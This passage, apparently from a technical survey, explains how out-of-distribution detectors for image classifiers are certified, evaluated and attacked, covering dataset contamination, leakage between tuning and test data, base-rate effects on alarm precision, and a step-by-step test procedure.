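ProoD matches the accuracy of an ordinary network and OE's detection of unaltered outliers, which supports the "almost for free" in the title. It isn't necessarily more robust than GOOD, because its true worst case lies between 53.3% and 54.1%, while GOOD's could be anywhere from 43.4% to 76.8%. ACET's results show why the proof is useful. In the GOOD study, attacks lowered ACET's AUROC on house numbers only to 88.0%, but a different set of attacks lowered the retrained version's to 4.6%.

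The guarantee is weaker on CIFAR-100, at 19.7% with house numbers as outliers. On larger images of nine kinds of animals, the guarantee was 57.5% with flowers as outliers and 65.7% with cars, at an accuracy of 97.3%. An operator can also attach a certified discriminator to an existing OE classifier without retraining the classifier, but this lowered the guarantee for flowers to 50.1%.

### Inputs outside the certificates

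None of these proofs shows that a classifier will have low confidence on an unaltered outlier of a new kind. GOOD and ProoD can compute an upper limit on confidence for any image, but nothing forces that limit to be low. If the discriminator classifies a fox as in-distribution and the classifier labels it a dog, the limit will be correct but too high to help. The guaranteed AUROCs are proven only for the particular images in each test set. They stayed above zero on datasets absent from training, but this is an empirical finding that depends on the training outliers, just as OE's success does.

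The neighbourhood guarantees in GOOD and ProoD also cover only small changes to each pixel value. A change of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps in an ordinary digital image. Rotating an outlier, changing its contrast or pasting a small patch onto it usually alters some pixels by much more. The guarantees don't protect familiar inputs either, so an attacker could still alter a picture of a cat until the detector rejects it.

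Even within the certified range, a guaranteed AUROC doesn't ensure that the detector will flag an altered outlier at a practical threshold. If accepting 95% of familiar inputs requires a threshold of 60% confidence, proving that an outlier's confidence stays below 85% doesn't show whether the detector will reject it. Meinke and colleagues found that no method available in 2021, including their own, could prove a useful limit on the share of altered outliers accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar inputs.

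## Testing a trained detector

A published AUROC of 97% may be inaccurate because the researchers tuned the detector on the outliers they tested, or because some of those outliers show known classes. Even if the AUROC was measured correctly, an operator can't use it alone to predict how many of the detector's alarms will be right.

### Separate sources for training, tuning and testing

A source of outliers can influence a detector even if it supplies no training images. Lee and colleagues, for example, tuned their GAN method on each test source. Splitting one source at random into a tuning part and a test part only partly solves this problem. The detector can't have memorised the test images, but they still show the same kinds of outlier as the tuning images, often from the same camera. A claim about unseen kinds of outlier requires keeping whole sources separate. A detector trained on outliers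 therefore needs one group of sources for the training loss, another for choosing settings, and a third that nobody uses until the settings are final.

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, used such a split with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. They trained their own network with photographs of food as outliers, used images of house numbers to select its best version during training, and tested it on eight other datasets, including birds, flowers and handwritten digits.

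Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, measured how much it matters when the test outliers come from a new source. Their OD-test uses one familiar dataset and two outlier datasets. They fit a detector, including its threshold, using the familiar data and the first outlier dataset, then measure its accuracy on an equal mixture of familiar inputs and outliers from the second. Seven image datasets and two kinds of noise gave 308 combinations for each method.

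A binary classifier trained to separate the familiar data from the first outliers did so almost perfectly, but its average accuracy on the second outliers was 68%, where guessing would give 50%. In general, the methods with the most freedom to fit the first outliers gained the most from being tested on them again. ODIN did best on the larger images, but its average accuracy was below 80%.

Each binary classifier was trained on only one outlier dataset, and Shafaei and colleagues did not test Outlier Exposure (OE) with a large, varied collection, so the drop to 68% doesn't show that training on outliers is futile. Accuracy also depends on the threshold, not just on how well the detector ranks inputs. A threshold fitted to the first outlier dataset may be wrong for the second even if the ranking is good, which is a reason to set it using familiar inputs alone. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution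 Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) adopted the same kind of test and trained each network five times.

Choosing the network after seeing the test results can also cause leakage. In *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition*, Han, He and colleagues (2025) compared 22 post-hoc scores on images of plankton from Daya Bay in China. They trained nine network architectures, three times each, to recognise 54 categories. The near outliers were 26 other categories, mostly related plankton, and the far outliers included bubbles and particles from the same water.

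Their main tables report each score on the network where it did best on the test outliers. In those tables ViM, which combines the energy score with a measure of unusual features, clearly beats the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The detailed results for near outliers look different:

| Network | FPR95, MSP | FPR95, ViM | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for each score | 35.3% | 23.1% | 94.4% | 96.3% |
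| ResNet-50 | 42.3% | 44.6% | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 38.4% | 56.2% | 93.9% | 91.9% |

An operator with a ResNet-18 who chose ViM based on the main table would accept more than half of the near outliers. Picking the best of nine networks favours scores whose results vary widely between networks. Choosing the network using a separate set of tuning outliers would remove this advantage.

### Known classes among the test outliers

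A test is also misleading if its outliers show things the classifier knows. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of the common outlier sets for ImageNet-1K and looked for objects from its thousand classes. Leaving out unclear images, they found these shares of known-class images:

| Outlier set | Share showing a known class |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
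| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB, easy / hard | 53.4% / 41.6% |
| COOD | 38.2% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% |
| 360 open-set classes | 26.9% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Sometimes a whole category overlaps, as with "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases, the category's name matches no ImageNet class but some of its images do. The texture "striped", for example, includes pictures of zebras, so filtering out categories by name can't remove all the overlap from a test set.

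The contamination puts a floor under the measured error. If c is the share of known-class images, a the share of those the detector accepts, and f its true acceptance rate for outliers, then

$$\text{measured FPR} = c\,a + (1-c)\,f$$

A perfect detector that accepts 95% of known-class images would have a measured FPR of about 57% on Places. Contamination can also reverse the ranking of two detectors. Suppose a strong detector accepts 10% of true outliers and 95% of known-class images. A weaker one accepts 20% of true outliers but only 60% of known-class images, because it misses objects in the background. The strong detector's measured FPR on Places would be 60.6% and the weaker one's 43.8%, so the weaker detector would appear better.

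Bitterwolf and colleagues tested MSP and Mahalanobis distance on a vision transformer before and after removing known-class images from the test sets. On Species, the FPR fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points. Mahalanobis distance was better both before and after the removal, but contamination had hidden about seven points of its lead on each set. They also show pictures for which a vision transformer was penalised for correctly recognising a known object that a weaker ResNet-50 had missed.

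Bitterwolf and colleagues' replacement, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), contains 5,879 images in 64 classes, and they checked every image themselves. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another manually curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes. Clean labels make individual mistakes worth studying, but a test that has them is not necessarily representative. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose varied and difficult classes because nobody can draw a random sample of everything a classifier might encounter.

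### How many alarms are correct

When outliers are rare, most of a detector's flags are wrong, as an earlier example showed for a detector that caught 60% of outliers. Catching 90% helps only a little. If 1% of 10,000 inputs are outliers, a detector that catches 90% of them and accepts 95% of familiar inputs will flag 90 outliers and 495 familiar inputs, so only about 15% of its flags are right. On an equal mixture of outliers and familiar inputs, like the one in OD-test, about 95% of its flags would be right.

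In general, if π is the share of outliers, t the share of them caught and f the share of familiar inputs flagged,

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

Half of the flags in this example would be correct if the detector caught the same 90 outliers but flagged only 90 familiar inputs, which would require it to accept about 99.1% of all familiar inputs.

AUROC doesn't show this because it doesn't depend on π and because it averages over all thresholds, including many that no operator would use. For example, two detectors could each have an AUROC of 90% on a test set of 100 outliers and 9,900 familiar inputs. The first ranks 90 outliers below every familiar input and the other 10 above every familiar input, so it can catch 90 outliers without a false alarm. The second ranks all the outliers just above the lowest-scoring 10% of familiar inputs, so it must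 flag 990 familiar inputs before it catches any outliers, and at best about 9% of its flags are right.

In practice, two scores with nearly the same AUROC can differ sharply at a given threshold. In the plankton test with near outliers, OpenMax, which reserves some probability for an unknown class, had an AUROC of 90.4%, and Residual, which measures unusual features, had 90.5%. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, OpenMax accepted 89.0% of the outliers and Residual accepted 56.9%.

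A stricter limit on false alarms makes a detector miss more outliers. If the threshold accepts 99% of familiar plankton instead of 95%, the share of near outliers that ViM accepts rises from 23.1% to 64.3%, even on its best network. If 1% of inputs were outliers, the share of flags that were correct would rise from about 13% to 27%, but ViM would catch 36 of every 100 outliers instead of 77.

Outliers can be common. Han and colleagues note that most raw plankton images are noise. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 images show bubbles or particles. ViM's best FPR95 on such images is 13.8%, so at that threshold it would keep 950 of the 1,000 plankton images and about 1,240 images of bubbles and particles. Fewer than half of the accepted images would show plankton, even though the AUROC is 97.6%.

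### Averages that hide the worst outliers

Adding easy test sets improves a detector's average score without improving the detector. On the same type of network, Mahalanobis distance accepted 44.6% of the plankton images that were similar to the training data, 21.4% of the images of bubbles and particles, and none of the images from seven unrelated datasets, such as house numbers and scenes. Its average FPR95 over all nine sets is 7.3%, but the 44.6% is more relevant to an operator who expects new species of plankton.

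A detector's average result on a dataset can hide large differences between outlier classes. A pretrained vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance had the lowest average false positive rate on NINCO. It still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which it often confused with sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, which it confused with bagels. A classifier trained on the larger ImageNet-21K identified 92% of the fur seals correctly, so they can be recognised. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every outlier class.

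Very simple images can also reveal faults that tests with natural photographs don't. Bitterwolf and colleagues built 17 "unit tests" from synthetic images and suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images as in-distribution. A ConvNeXt network trained only on ImageNet-1K accepted every plain black, white and grey image when scored with ViM or Mahalanobis distance, but none when scored with MSP. A broken camera or a covered lens could produce such images.

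### Held-out classes, repeated runs and a fair baseline

Researchers can create near outliers by removing some classes from the labelled data before training and using them only in the test. These outliers come from the same camera and processing as the training images, so the detector can't identify them by resizing artefacts or file compression. The plankton benchmark does this with its 26 near categories. Because the final classifier will be trained on all the classes, including those held out for the test, its results may differ, so it helps to repeat the test with different classes held out. Researchers also need to test on outliers from other sources, because no held-out plankton resembles a black frame.

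Testing a single trained network gives little evidence about small differences between methods, because results vary between runs. In the plankton study, the standard deviation of FPR95 on near outliers across three runs of ResNet-18 was 3.9 points for MSP and 17.0 points for ASH, which alters the network's activations. If two methods each have a standard deviation of 4 points over three independent runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is about 3.3 points, so a lead of three points would be weak evidence that one method is better. The number of outliers matters too, since an FPR of 20% measured on 400 outliers has a standard error of 2 points even for one fixed network.

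Researchers should also compare a trained detector with a plain classifier that has the same architecture and training schedule, and score that classifier with several post-hoc methods. These should include MSP, even though it is old, because Bitterwolf and colleagues found that only relative Mahalanobis distance and scores based on cosine similarity beat it fairly consistently across networks on NINCO. Researchers should use the tuning outliers to choose both the best post-hoc score and the trained detector's settings.

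### Altering outliers to fool the detector

An attacker can search for small pixel changes that make an outlier look familiar. Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran this search against many detectors, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8 of its 255 steps. That is about three times the change covered by the CIFAR-10 certificates in the previous section. They also altered familiar images to make them look like outliers. The AUROCs below are averages over the eight test sets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data:

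| Detector | Unaltered | Outliers altered | Familiar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, Mahalanobis distance | 99.5% | 49.5% | 13.6% | 0.0% |
| Vision transformer, MSP | 97.5% | 17.2% | 44.8% | 0.2% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 44.7% | 15.6% | 6.7% |
| ALOE, MSP | 84.3% | 53.8% | 66.4% | 28.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 86.2% | 83.7% | 69.3% |

The vision transformer with Mahalanobis distance was nearly perfect on unaltered images, but small changes to the outliers reduced its performance to chance. ATOM trains on difficult outliers and aims to resist altered outliers only. ALOE adds altered familiar images and altered outliers to OE's training. Azizmalayeri and colleagues propose ATD, which trains a discriminator on robust features, using altered familiar images, altered real outliers and generated outlier features. ATD lost some accuracy on unaltered outliers but performed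 far better under attack.

They ran the search for 100 steps against ATD and 10 against most of the others, so the comparison doesn't favour their own method in that respect. But a failed search proves less than the certificates in the previous section.

The search must also target the detection score. OSAD, an earlier defence, kept an AUROC of 81.3% when the attack tried to change the class label but only 54.4% when it targeted the detection score. A test that attacks only the classifier can therefore overstate a detector's robustness. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) points out that an in-distribution image slightly altered to fool the classifier is still in-distribution, so a detector that doesn't flag it hasn't failed. The detectors in the paper's experiments rarely flagged such images.

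Small pixel changes are only one kind of attack. *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) notes that a model can resist noise-like changes and still fail against others. How much adversarial testing a detector needs depends on its use. People will look for weaknesses in a content filter, while a plankton camera is more likely to have a dirty lens than to be attacked.

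### Tests in medicine and marine monitoring

Methods that do well on photographs may not be the best choice for other data. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) evaluated 24 post-hoc methods on 14 medical datasets in *OpenMIBOOD*, with tissue samples, surgical video and brain scans as the familiar data. They conclude that results from large benchmarks of natural images don't carry over to medical images, where choosing a method from those benchmarks would probably give worse detection.

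The test sets reflect how medical images change. The surgical-instrument classifier's familiar frames contain no smoke, and frames with medium or heavy smoke serve as a covariate shift. Near outliers show other operations with different instruments, and far outliers include bowel polyps and eye surgery. The brain-scan classifier separates healthy people from people with Alzheimer's disease. Its near outliers include CT scans of people from the same study, because a classifier trained on MRI may not work on CT even though the diagnosis hasn't changed.

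Gutbrod and colleagues test whether a detector can tell familiar images from images of the same classes in new conditions, rather than counting both as familiar. This test suits a hospital that wants to know when its scanner has changed. They split every outlier dataset into a tuning part and a test part, so the detectors were tuned for the same kinds of shift they were tested on. That is easier than detecting a kind of shift nobody expected.

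In the plankton study, the scores' performance still depended on the network after tuning. The best setting for ReAct was the same on every network, but its AUROC on near outliers was 93.7% with a ResNet-18 and 71.3% with a ResNet-50. A score based on nearest neighbours, which also had the same best setting on every network, reached 94.0% and 94.9%. The best setting could also change with the random seed alone. For ASH on a vision transformer, the search chose percentiles of 95, 65 and 80 in three runs. An operator who copies a published setting to a new network should therefore tune and test it again.

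Neither benchmark includes detectors trained on outliers. The benchmark results provide a baseline for such detectors in these domains, but don't show whether the extra training would be worthwhile.

### A test procedure

1. Write down what the detector should reject, how common such inputs will be, and whether it should accept known classes in new conditions.
2. Assign whole outlier sources to training, tuning or testing. Hold out some classes of the familiar dataset for the test, and add far outliers and simple faults such as black frames.
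3. Inspect the test outliers by eye and remove any that show a known class. If there are too many to check, inspect a random sample from each source and report the contamination rate.
4. Train the detector and a plain classifier with the same architecture and schedule, using at least three random seeds for each.
5. Choose the settings, the network and the detection score on the tuning sources, for the plain classifier as well. Set the threshold on familiar inputs that neither network trained on.
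6. Fix all these choices and run the test. Report AUROC and the share of outliers accepted for each source separately, at thresholds that accept 95% and 99% of familiar inputs. Name the worst source, and give the spread between seeds and the classification accuracy.
7. Calculate how many flags would be right at the expected share of outliers.
8. If someone might try to fool the detector, search for small changes to the test outliers that improve their detection scores, and repeat the search with more steps.
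9. If the results lead to a change in the detector, move the test sources to the tuning group and find new ones for the next test.
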